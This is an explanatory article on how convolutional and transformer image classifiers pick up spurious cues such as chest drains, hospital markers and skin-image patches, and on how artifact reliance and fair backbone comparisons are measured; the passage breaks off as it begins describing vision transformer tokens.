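# Convolutional and Transformer Backbones and Spurious Correlations in Medical Image Classifiers

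## What are shortcuts in medical images, and what are the two kinds of network?

Medical image classifiers are programs that take a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and return the probability of a disease. Nearly all current ones are neural networks. A network learns its own rule from thousands of images labeled with a diagnosis, rather than being programmed with the signs of the disease. That rule can depend on anything that distinguishes the sick from the healthy in those images, even if it has nothing to do with illness.

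### The chest-drain case

The best-known example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is plainly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined an existing DenseNet-121 classifier for CXR14, a public set of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and found that pneumothoraces without a drain were strikingly common among the cases it had missed. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set as drained or undrained so that the team could score the two groups separately.

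In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect), was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. According to the conference version of the paper, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), the network caught 99% of the drained cases and 85% of the undrained ones at a threshold that correctly clears half of the images without pneumothorax. Finding the undrained cases matters more because patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

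Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern in other data. They trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of 224,314 chest X-rays, and tested it on 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 without, changing only the proportion of pneumothorax images that showed a chest drain. The AUC was 0.77 when none had drains, 0.81 when half did, and 0.85 when all did. On NIH images the same network did worse and the gap was wider, with an AUC of 0.66 without drains and 0.81 with them.

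It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the drain itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that radiologists also commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces, so a network that ignored drains might still do worse on undrained cases. The positive predictive values (the share of alarms that are correct) differ more sharply, at 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but this measure tends to drop when cases are few, and undrained cases made up only a fifth of the total. When the team sorted the test pneumothoraces by the network's internal features, one cluster had many errors and 17% drains, and another had few errors and 84% drains. This is stronger evidence, but it is still a correlation. Neither team erased a drain from an otherwise unchanged X-ray to see whether the score fell. That test would have measured artifact reliance, which is how much a classifier's output changes when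 only the artifact is added, removed or altered.

Some networks show little or no gap between images with and without drains. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested the image half of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that the network ignores drains. By their counts, the drain group also included thousands of images without pneumothorax, and when every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't show which ones have pneumothorax. The drain labels for those images came from another network, and three of the five images that the team checked by eye had a drain that the label missed. Their labels also put drains in 63% of the test pneumothoraces, so it is safer to say that "most" have drains than that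 80% do.

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah and colleagues (2021) give a stronger counterexample. They trace the problem to public datasets in which drains and pneumothorax occur together and drains are not labelled separately. Their own comprehensively trained network reached an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, and they conclude that such a network "can be resilient" in several clinically important subgroups.

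### The terms

The drain is an artifact, which is something visible in a medical image that is not part of the disease. Drains are spuriously correlated with pneumothorax, meaning that the statistical link between the cue and the diagnosis holds in the collected data but may not hold elsewhere. The link almost disappears in an emergency department, where patients arrive untreated. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spuriously correlated cue instead of signs of disease. Here, the shortcut is to diagnose pneumothorax because a drain is visible.

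Many authors use "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" interchangeably. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues define shortcuts as the correlations themselves, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as other terms in use. The distinction is useful when comparing networks, because the correlation is a property of the images, whereas the shortcut is specific to one trained network. Two networks trained on the same X-rays can depend to different degrees on the drains visible in them.

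A group is a set of images that share a diagnosis and an artifact status. The drain example has four groups: pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without a drain, no pneumothorax with a drain, and no pneumothorax without a drain. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test images that come from the same source as the training images and have the same distribution of artifacts. The overall AUC of 0.87 was also measured on such images, and cases with drains dominate it, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst.

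Standard training minimises average error on the training images with no correction for artifacts, so it does nothing to discourage the shortcut. If most pneumothoraces have a drain, a network can remove much of the error by detecting the drain, which is easier than detecting a faint line at the edge of a lung. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) links this to "simplicity bias", the tendency of neural networks to learn the easiest rule that works.

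### Where the correlations come from

Treatment produces other correlations besides the one with drains. Boland and colleagues mention that a network can use ECG cables as a sign of atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. Surgical ink plays a similar role in skin images, because clinicians draw around the spots that interest them.

Differences in referral and equipment tend to act together as shortcuts. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined portable X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was more common in X-rays from the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in those from the emergency department (32.8%), as expected from how patients are referred. The two departments also used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were archived with inverted greys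 and a different style of printed text. A network could tell the departments apart without error. The researchers noticed the differences between the images only afterwards, when they looked through them by hand.

Merging datasets from different hospitals can create a far stronger correlation than exists in any one hospital's data. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so Zech and colleagues could reach an AUC of 0.861 on the merged set by ranking patients by hospital alone. They then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying the rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images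 from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its AUCs are imprecise, but the gain at the original two hospitals clearly came from something that did not help in Indiana.

The early work on COVID-19 repeated the mistake on a larger scale. Many teams took their COVID-19 X-rays, which came from adults, from one source and their comparison images from another, often a public set of children aged one to five, as *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* notes. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) argues that networks in such studies were probably using age-related features, such as the size of the rib cage, as a proxy for the disease. Several of those studies had reported accuracies above 92% with all sources mixed. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using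 machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) also describes the problem of "Frankenstein" datasets, which people assemble from older datasets and release under a new name. A team can then train and test on overlapping images that it believes come from separate sources.

### Artifacts by form

Much of the medical evidence on artifacts comes from dermoscopy, in which a clinician examines or photographs a mole through a lighted magnifier held on or close to the skin. The table groups the artifacts in skin and radiology images by how they look.

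| Form | Skin images | X-rays and MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Small and local | ruler, ink, coloured patch, hair | drain, ECG cable, stamped text, metal side marker |
| Spread over the image | colour cast, lighting | scanner type, noise, smoothing, inverted greys |
| Geometric | orientation, framing of the mole | patient position, size of the body in the frame |

Some of these artifacts are very common. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined the 25,331 dermoscopy images in ISIC 2019, a widely used public set, and found vignetting (a dark circular border from the lens) in 9,187, ruler marks in 3,445 and ink in 621. These counts don't measure how strongly each artifact correlates with the diagnosis, and a ruler that appears equally often beside harmless and malignant moles offers no shortcut. Vignetting fits the table badly because it is partly a matter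 of framing and partly a darkening of a large area. Hair is local where one strand crosses a mole and closer to a texture where it covers the whole field.

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts shortcuts by origin, separating patient-level cues such as sex and anatomy from external ones (devices, tags) and imaging ones (noise, blur, differences in intensity). That scheme helps someone who wants to fix the data. Form matters more for comparing network designs, because a network receives only pixels, with no record of their origin, and one origin can produce two forms. For example, the random noise from counting photons appears as independent grain in an X-ray and as connected streaks in a CT scan. The noise can also be too faint to see. Juodelyte and colleagues added noise that faint, and their networks still relied on it.

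Some experimental evidence suggests that a shortcut's form matters. Boland and colleagues attached small test classifiers to the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and found that cues spread through the image showed up in earlier layers than cues confined to one spot. When Pedersen and colleagues tried this with real drains, the curves ran flat until the 13th of 16 building blocks and then separated, as expected for a local cue. Their test with scanner type was inconclusive because one scanner had only four pneumothorax images in the test set. Both studies used only convolutional networks.

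A single cue can also take more than one form. Zech and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital, and these responded strongly to the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the field. Yet when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so painting over the marker would not have hidden the source. Geometric cues have had less systematic study than the other two forms, although the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that COVID-19 networks had used patient positioning along with text markers. For MRI, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) names the scanner's manufacturer as a known shortcut.

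### The two families of network

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, which is the main network, turns the image into features (a list of numbers). A small classification layer then turns the features into a diagnosis. Convolutional networks and vision transformers are two ways to build the backbone.

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters across the whole image and combines the local results layer by layer. For example, a filter may cover only three by three pixels and respond to a dark edge wherever it appears. The next layer applies filters to those responses, so later layers respond to larger and more complex shapes. The network combines information from opposite corners of the image only after many layers. ResNet, a family of CNNs, adds the input of each block of layers back to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. DenseNet, the network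 used in the drain study, passes the output of each layer to all later layers in the same block. ConvNeXt is a more recent CNN that keeps convolution but borrows many design choices from vision transformers, such as larger filters. This makes it useful in comparisons for separating the effect of convolution from the effect of an older design.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a token, a vector that represents it. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. In each layer, every token draws information from every other token, in proportions that depend on the tokens' contents, so the token for a square containing a mole can take in information about a ruler at the far edge of the image from the first layer. At the end, the network condenses the tokens into one vector for the classification layer. *Beyond Classification*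 (2026) suggests that this last step may be a further source of shortcuts, because the condensed vector can support a correct answer while reflecting little of the lesion, but it also calls the question underexplored in medical images. ViT is the name of both the family and its original member. DeiT keeps the original's layout but changes the training so that the network doesn't need an enormous image collection. Swin, also a transformer, lets tokens exchange information only within small windows, which shift from one layer to the next. Information therefore needs several layers to travel between all the tokens, much as it spreads in steps through a CNN.

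Researchers seldom train either kind of backbone from scratch. In pre-training, the network first learns from a large general collection, typically ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects. In fine-tuning, training continues on the medical task, usually with far fewer images. Zech and colleagues give the usual reasons for this approach, which are that training is shorter and more likely to succeed, and the network is less prone to memorise its examples. However, people often shrink a large radiograph to 224 by 224 pixels to fit a pre-trained network. This removes fine findings, which in their view can push the network towards confounding cues. For example, shrinking might erase the thin edge of a small pneumothorax but would usually leave a chest drain visible.

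## How is artifact reliance measured, and what makes a comparison of backbones fair?

Researchers measure how much a network depends on a shortcut by comparing its accuracy between groups of images, or by altering the images and recording how the output changes. Both approaches work with any backbone, but a difference between two backbones can still come from how they were trained, tuned and selected.

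### Accuracy by group

Suppose a test set has $n$ images, group $g$ contains $n_g$ of them, and the network diagnoses $c_g$ of those correctly. Then

$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{c_g}{n_g}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g c_g = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{Acc}_g$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{Gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{average}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}}$$

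Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a network can misclassify nearly all of a small group with little effect on the average. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, regardless of that group's size. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses the equivalent worst-group error. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of robustness to them, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) treats a large gap between average and worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance on them.

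The two accuracies can differ, as in this invented example. In a test set of 1,000 skin images, a coloured patch (a sticker beside the mole) appears mostly with benign moles.

| Group | Images | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, no patch | 90 | 81 (90%) | 72 (80%) |
| Melanoma, patch | 10 | 2 (20%) | 7 (70%) |
| Benign, patch | 400 | 396 (99%) | 368 (92%) |
| Benign, no patch | 500 | 460 (92%) | 455 (91%) |
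| All | 1,000 | 939 (93.9%) | 902 (90.2%) |

Model A's average accuracy is 3.7 points higher than Model B's, but its worst-group accuracy is 50 points lower. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is 73.9 points for Model A and 20.2 for Model B. *Out of Spuriousity* also uses a second gap, which is overall accuracy minus accuracy on a balanced test set where the artifact and the diagnosis are uncorrelated. If all four groups in this example were the same size, Model A would score about 75% and Model B about 83%, so the second gap is about 19 points for A and 7 for B.

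A difference of 20% against 70% looks decisive, but it depends on ten images. The 95% Wilson interval, a range of plausible true accuracies that behaves well in small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n_g} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_g} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n_g^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n_g}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy. With $n_g = 10$ it runs from about 6 to 51% for Model A and from 40 to 89% for Model B. The intervals overlap, so the ranking is not established.

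Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude test when both models have classified the same images, but McNemar's test, which is more sensitive, doesn't clearly separate the models either. It counts only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong. In the best case for Model B, its seven successes include both of Model A's, which leaves five images in B's favour and none in A's. A split that uneven would arise by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 melanomas in the group and the same percentages, the intervals would be 13 to 29% and 60 to 78%, and the ranking would be clear. The intervals for overall accuracy already don't overlap (92.2 to 95.2% and 88.2 to 91.9%), so the test set is large enough to rank the models on ordinary images but has too few of the images that matter for the shortcut.

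Low worst-group accuracy can also have causes other than an artifact. The group may be harder to classify, as with the small undrained pneumothoraces, or one diagnosis may be rare. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. On their CheXpert task, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.7%. Resampling the training images to balance the diagnoses raised it to 74.3% without any information about other attributes, so most of the shortfall probably came from the imbalance between diagnoses. Worst-group accuracy also depends on the decision threshold. Lowering the score at which a network reports melanoma raises its accuracy in both melanoma groups without changing how much the patch influences the score. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have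 lower worst-case precision, meaning more false alarms, and they warn against using worst-group accuracy alone in medical diagnosis.

### Changing the artifact

A direct measurement of artifact reliance keeps everything else in the image the same. Let $p(x_i)$ be the network's probability of disease for image $x_i$, and let $x_i^{+a}$ be the same image with the artifact inserted. Across $n$ images, the mean change and the mean absolute change are

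$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p(x_i^{+a}) - p(x_i)\right], \qquad \Delta_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p(x_i^{+a}) - p(x_i)\right|$$

For removal, the edited image is the one without the artifact. A negative $\Delta$ for the patch would mean that adding it makes the network less likely to predict melanoma. The absolute version is useful because rises and falls can cancel out in $\Delta$. A third measure, the flip rate, is the share of images whose diagnosis changes.

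Researchers can paste in a real artifact, paint over an existing one, or have a diffusion model (an image generator) redraw the image. Any edit may leave its own marks, which the network may respond to. A sensible control is to make an equally large edit with a neutral object and subtract its effect.

Comparing $\Delta$ between backbones is also difficult because a given change in probability doesn't mean the same thing in every network. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, measured calibration error, the average mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On ImageNet photographs it was 1.4 points for ViT-B/16, 2.9 for ConvNeXt-B and 8.4 for Swin-B. In a very confident network, an artifact may move the probability only from 0.999 to 0.99, even though the odds of disease fall tenfold. Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$,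 make such changes visible, so they are worth reporting along with the flip rate.

A conflict test measures accuracy on images where the presence or absence of the artifact suggests the wrong diagnosis. *The Clever Hans Mirage* lists this accuracy as a separate measure, usually for the groups that are rarest in training. Pooling those groups can mislead. In the invented example, a patch is evidence against melanoma and its absence is weak evidence for it, so the conflicting groups are melanomas with a patch and benign moles without one. Both models get 462 of those 510 images right, or 90.6%. The pooled accuracy hides the difference between the models because 500 of the images are benign moles and only ten are melanomas.

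Pinto and colleagues ran two tests of this type on ordinary photographs. In one, each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. When they randomised the photograph, all 13 networks stayed above 95% accuracy, but when they randomised the digit, all of them dropped to between 48 and 53%, about the level of guessing. Both families had learned to use the digit, which was the easier cue, and ignore the photograph. However, few real artifacts predict the label perfectly, as the digit did, and the test cannot rank the networks because all of them failed it.

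Their other test replaced the background of a photograph with one from the same class or from a random class, and measured reliance on background as the difference in accuracy between the two. Both versions contain a pasted background, so taking the difference largely removes the effect of the editing. The difference was 2.9 points for the largest ConvNeXt, 4.0 for ViT-L/16, 4.5 for Swin-L and 7.0 for the smallest of the older ResNet-style networks. The range among the convolutional networks was wider than the gap between the best CNN and the best transformer.

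### Masking the region that shows the disease

Inserting or removing an artifact only tests for artifacts that researchers already suspect. To test for reliance on artifacts without having to suspect a particular one, researchers can black out the part of the image that should show the disease. If the network can still make the diagnosis, it must be using something else.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, applied this to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection, with five possible findings. They made five versions of the data:

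- the full images
- the images with the lungs removed along their outline
- the images with the whole rectangle around the lungs removed
- only the lungs
- only the rectangle around the lungs

They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested them on all five. Even with the rectangle removed in both training and testing, the lowest AUC for any finding was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia. For every finding, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. With only the outlined lungs visible, they were close to or below chance for some findings.

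Some signs of disease remain visible without the lungs, which partly explains this. An enlarged heart can still be seen when only the lungs are missing, and fluid around the lungs can lie outside the outline. To check, the researchers gave a radiology resident 75 images across the five versions. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the findings, and the resident identified two, one of them an enlarged heart. This supports the view that the networks used cues with no clinical meaning, but the test was small and its only reader had no training on masked images, whereas some of the networks had trained on thousands of them.

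The team also tested the networks on 22,004 full images from the NIH collection. Networks trained on images without the lungs reached AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63, as expected if they had learned cues peculiar to PadChest. But networks trained on the lungs alone reached only 0.51 to 0.67, so a poor result at another hospital doesn't by itself identify a shortcut.

The same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye shows that masking cannot expose a misleading cue inside the diagnostic region. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye, and particularly from the size of the pale cup inside it relative to the disc. Networks trained and tested without the disc performed near chance (AUC 0.58 with the outline removed, 0.44 with the rectangle removed), while those given only the disc reached 0.78, as expected of networks without shortcuts. But when the researchers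 slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images alone, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0. These networks were responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma.

*Mask of Truth* covers only one CNN. Extending it to a ViT would require retraining both backbones on the masked images, as well as testing networks trained on full ones. A large black area is unfamiliar to a network trained without one, and it may reduce the two backbones' performance by different amounts, regardless of how much they rely on artifacts.

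### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced the output most. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from the feature maps $A^k$ in a late layer, each of which is a grid of numbers. It averages the gradient of the score $y^c$ for diagnosis $c$ over the $Z$ positions in the grid, uses the result as a weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

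$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

SHAP, the method in *Mask of Truth*, instead covers different pieces of the image and estimates how much each contributes to the output.

Attribution maps are useful for spotting artifacts that a network may rely on. In X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, Sourget and colleagues found that SHAP marked pacemakers as well as the heart, so a follow-up test could remove the pacemakers. Maps are much less useful for cues that have no location, such as scanner noise. They also don't show which property of a marked region the network uses. In the eye photographs, SHAP marked the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but the network may have been using only its size.

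Heat maps from a CNN and a ViT are not directly comparable, partly because their grids differ. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last grid of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells and ViT-B/16 has 14 by 14 tokens, so the ViT's map can look sharper just because its grid is finer. Also, a late CNN cell depends mostly on the area around its own position, but a late ViT token contains information from the whole image, so a bright square in the ViT's map may not mark where the evidence was. Some researchers plot a ViT's attention weights instead. These weights show how much information passed from one token to another, but not which diagnosis that information supported.

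In *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*, Gu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of each Grad-CAM map's total lay in its brightest 10% of pixels. For correctly classified images, this share was 71% in ViT-B/16 and 48% in EfficientNet-B3, a CNN. They attribute the difference to the different kinds of features the two models use. Within ViT-B/16, the share differed by only two percentage points between correct and incorrect classifications. The dataset had no lesion outlines, so these percentages measure how concentrated a map is but not whether it highlights the lesion.

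Comparing features directly can also mislead. Sourget and colleagues found that the features of full eye photographs were far more similar to those of photographs without the disc (0.97, where 1 means identical in direction) than to those of the disc alone (0.69). Yet the networks could barely diagnose glaucoma without the disc. It is better to compare backbones by covering the same region in the same images and recording how the output changes, because this requires no access to their internal layers.

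### What must be equal between backbones

A fair comparison gives every backbone the same pre-training data, network size, image resolution, augmentation (random changes to the training images), optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), tuning effort, number of random seeds and rule for choosing the final model. Early comparisons of CNNs and transformers often differed in several of these at once. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that others had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B with 86 million, often using different pre-training and augmentation as well.

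Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has about 22 million parameters, after training both to roughly 77% accuracy on ImageNet. They attacked both by pasting textured patches over as much as 10% of the image. ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%, but only DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. With CutMix, ResNet-50 reached 49.1%. Augmentation alone can therefore produce a gap of nearly 30 points between backbones. The experiment doesn't measure artifact reliance, because an attack patch is designed to cause errors, whereas a medical artifact correlates with a diagnosis.

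Other gaps remained, including one on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, where DeiT-S reached 12.2% accuracy and the best-trained ResNet-50 in that comparison reached 6.3%. Bai and colleagues attributed this gap to the transformer's design. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes this and reports that CNNs with a few changes to their architecture can outperform transformers on unfamiliar images. CNN designs vary too much for a result about ResNet-50 to show whether transformers are more robust than CNNs in general.

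Pinto and colleagues argue that giving both families the same training recipe can itself be unfair. Bai and colleagues cut DeiT's usual training from 300 passes through the data to 100, and when they restored the longer schedule, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 79.9%. Their tests also showed that AdamW, the optimiser that suits transformers, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about a percentage point. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained each network with its own recipe, included ConvNeXt and gave all the main models the same pre-training. They found that neither family consistently outperformed the other.

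Comparing networks at their best helps someone choose a finished product, but it cannot isolate what self-attention contributes. Matching every setting isolates the architecture only if the settings suit both networks. Giving each network the same tuning effort is a reasonable compromise. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each training method, kept the best and repeated it with three random seeds. On one dataset of bird photographs, the worst-group accuracy of standard training was 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so a single run could easily reverse a close ranking. Their comparison of ResNets with ViTs on images gave mixed worst-group results.

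Comparisons of backbones usually take too little care over model size and image resolution. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have just over 300 million parameters, but Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/32 needs about 15 billion operations per image and ViT-L/16 about 61 billion, because smaller patches produce more tokens. They also found that changing only how the test images were resized and cropped raised the ImageNet accuracy of one large ResNet-style network from 78.2% to 84.5%. On ImageNet-A, the smallest such network rose from 11.0% to 26.9%, overtaking ViT-B/16. ImageNet-A is itself biased against ResNets, because its creators chose photographs that ResNets got wrong. A medical conflict test built from a CNN's mistakes would be unfair to CNNs in the same way.

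The choice of metric can also exaggerate a gap. When Pinto and colleagues tested how well networks detect unfamiliar images, the area under the precision-recall curve was 23.3% for the smallest ResNet-style network and 64.6% for ViT-L/16. Swapping which class counted as positive changed these to 90.2% and 97.9%. The area under the ROC curve was 65.2% and 90.6% either way. Medical datasets are often just as unbalanced as this test set.

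### A ranking that reversed

The polyp benchmark by Gu and colleagues shows how much a ranking can depend on the choice of test images. They trained five networks to sort 5,000 endoscopy images into five classes. They first used a single split with 500 test images, and later used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five times, holding out a different part each time.

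| Network | Single split (%) | Cross-validation (%) | Optimiser | Maximum passes | Pixels per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 97.2 | 95.12 ± 0.72 | AdamW | 60 | 224 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 96.2 | 95.90 ± 0.35 | AdamW | 60 | 300 |
| ResNet50 | 96.2 | 91.74 ± 0.74 | SGD | 20 | 224 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.0 | 90.32 ± 0.70 | SGD | 60 | 224 |
| VGG16 | 92.8 | 88.50 ± 1.72 | SGD | 20 | 224 |

ViT-B/16 led on the single split by one percentage point, which is five images. Under cross-validation, EfficientNet-B3 led by 0.8 points, and McNemar's test gave a probability of 0.010 for a difference that large arising by chance. Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the unreliability of a single split. That is plausible for the top two, but ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16 all lost more than four points, which is more than chance would normally explain in a sample of 500. The team retrained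 the networks between the two evaluations, so something else may also have changed.

The second ranking is more reliable than the first, but it isn't a fair comparison of architectures. EfficientNet-B3 received larger images than ViT-B/16 and had a simpler classification layer. The top two networks were also the only ones trained with AdamW. The benchmark measured only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show which network relies less on artifacts.

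### Choosing the final model

Training produces many candidate networks, one for each combination of settings and each pass through the data. Researchers usually keep the one with the highest accuracy on validation images, which they hold back from training. If those images come from the same source as the training images, they contain the artifact in the same proportions, and choosing by accuracy favors networks that use the shortcut. Suppose the 1,000 invented skin images were a validation set. Model A gets 37 more of them right than Model B, and 28 of those are benign moles with a patch, where the shortcut works. Its five extra mistakes on melanomas with a patch lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point.

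*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) describes this as overfitting to the biases of the validation set and illustrates it with a ResNet-34 trained on bird photographs. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that, on photographs of faces, many methods designed to reduce shortcuts did worse than standard training if average validation accuracy was used to choose when to stop training.

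Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules with the best possible choice in hindsight. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy lost 15.0 points of worst-group accuracy on average over six datasets, and 30.9 points on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest AUC lost 8.4 points on average. The best rule was to maximise accuracy on whichever diagnosis the network handles worst. It lost only 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert, and it needs no artifact labels.

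That rule does not reliably protect against shortcuts, however. In their analysis, CheXpert's main problem was imbalance, which the rule addresses directly. In the invented example, the rule would still select Model A, which finds 83 of the 100 melanomas, over Model B, which finds 79. Selecting against the shortcut requires validation images with artifact labels, including enough from the rare groups, because a choice based on ten images would depend mostly on luck. Researchers can get more of these images by inserting the artifact into copies of ordinary validation images. Whichever rule they choose, they need to apply it to both backbones. Selecting a CNN by overall accuracy and a ViT by worst-group accuracy could create a gap of many points between two backbones that are equally prone to the shortcut.

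## Why would convolution and self-attention respond differently to an artifact?

Suppose a skin image of 224 by 224 pixels shows a mole in the middle and a coloured patch near one corner. The patch is 48 pixels on each side and covers 4.6% of the image. As in the earlier invented example, most patches in the training images appear beside benign moles. Convolutional and transformer backbones can both learn to use this cue, but they process it differently.

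### The patch in a convolutional network

A convolutional layer computes its output $z$ for channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ as

$$z^k_{ij} = b^k + \sum_{u,v,c} W^k_{uvc}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $c$ runs over its channels (red, green and blue in the first layer), and $u$ and $v$ run over a small window, often three by three pixels. The network learns the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. Locality means that the sum covers only this window. Weight sharing means that $W$ doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$, so a filter that responds to the edge of the patch in one corner of the image also responds to it in any other corner.

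The area that can influence one output grows with depth. If layer $\ell$ has filters $f_\ell$ pixels wide and moves them $s_\ell$ pixels at a time, the width of that area is

$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + (f_\ell - 1)\prod_{m=1}^{\ell-1} s_m, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

Three stacked layers of three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time cover an area seven pixels wide. ResNet-50 also halves the resolution five times, and by its last layer the area covered is wider than the image. In principle, every cell of the final 7 by 7 map could respond to the patch, but each depends mostly on the pixels around its own position. Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, so the patch overlaps four of the 49 cells.

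Average pooling then reduces each feature map $A^k$ to one number, and the classification layer turns those numbers into a score $s$, the log-odds of melanoma:

$$h^k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad s = \beta + \sum_k w_k h^k = \beta + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}, \quad m_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The score is therefore an average of contributions $m_{ij}$ from the 49 cells, plus a constant. If the patch lowers the contribution of each of its four cells by 25 and doesn't change the others, $s$ falls by 100/49, or about 2.0, and the odds of melanoma fall almost eightfold. Averaging dilutes a small cue but doesn't limit its effect, because training can enlarge the weights and activations to compensate. In this simple case, the mole's contribution stays the same, and the patch's contribution adds to it or outweighs it.

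### The patch in a vision transformer

A ViT starts by turning each square $i$ into a token:

$$t_i = E\,p_i + e_i$$

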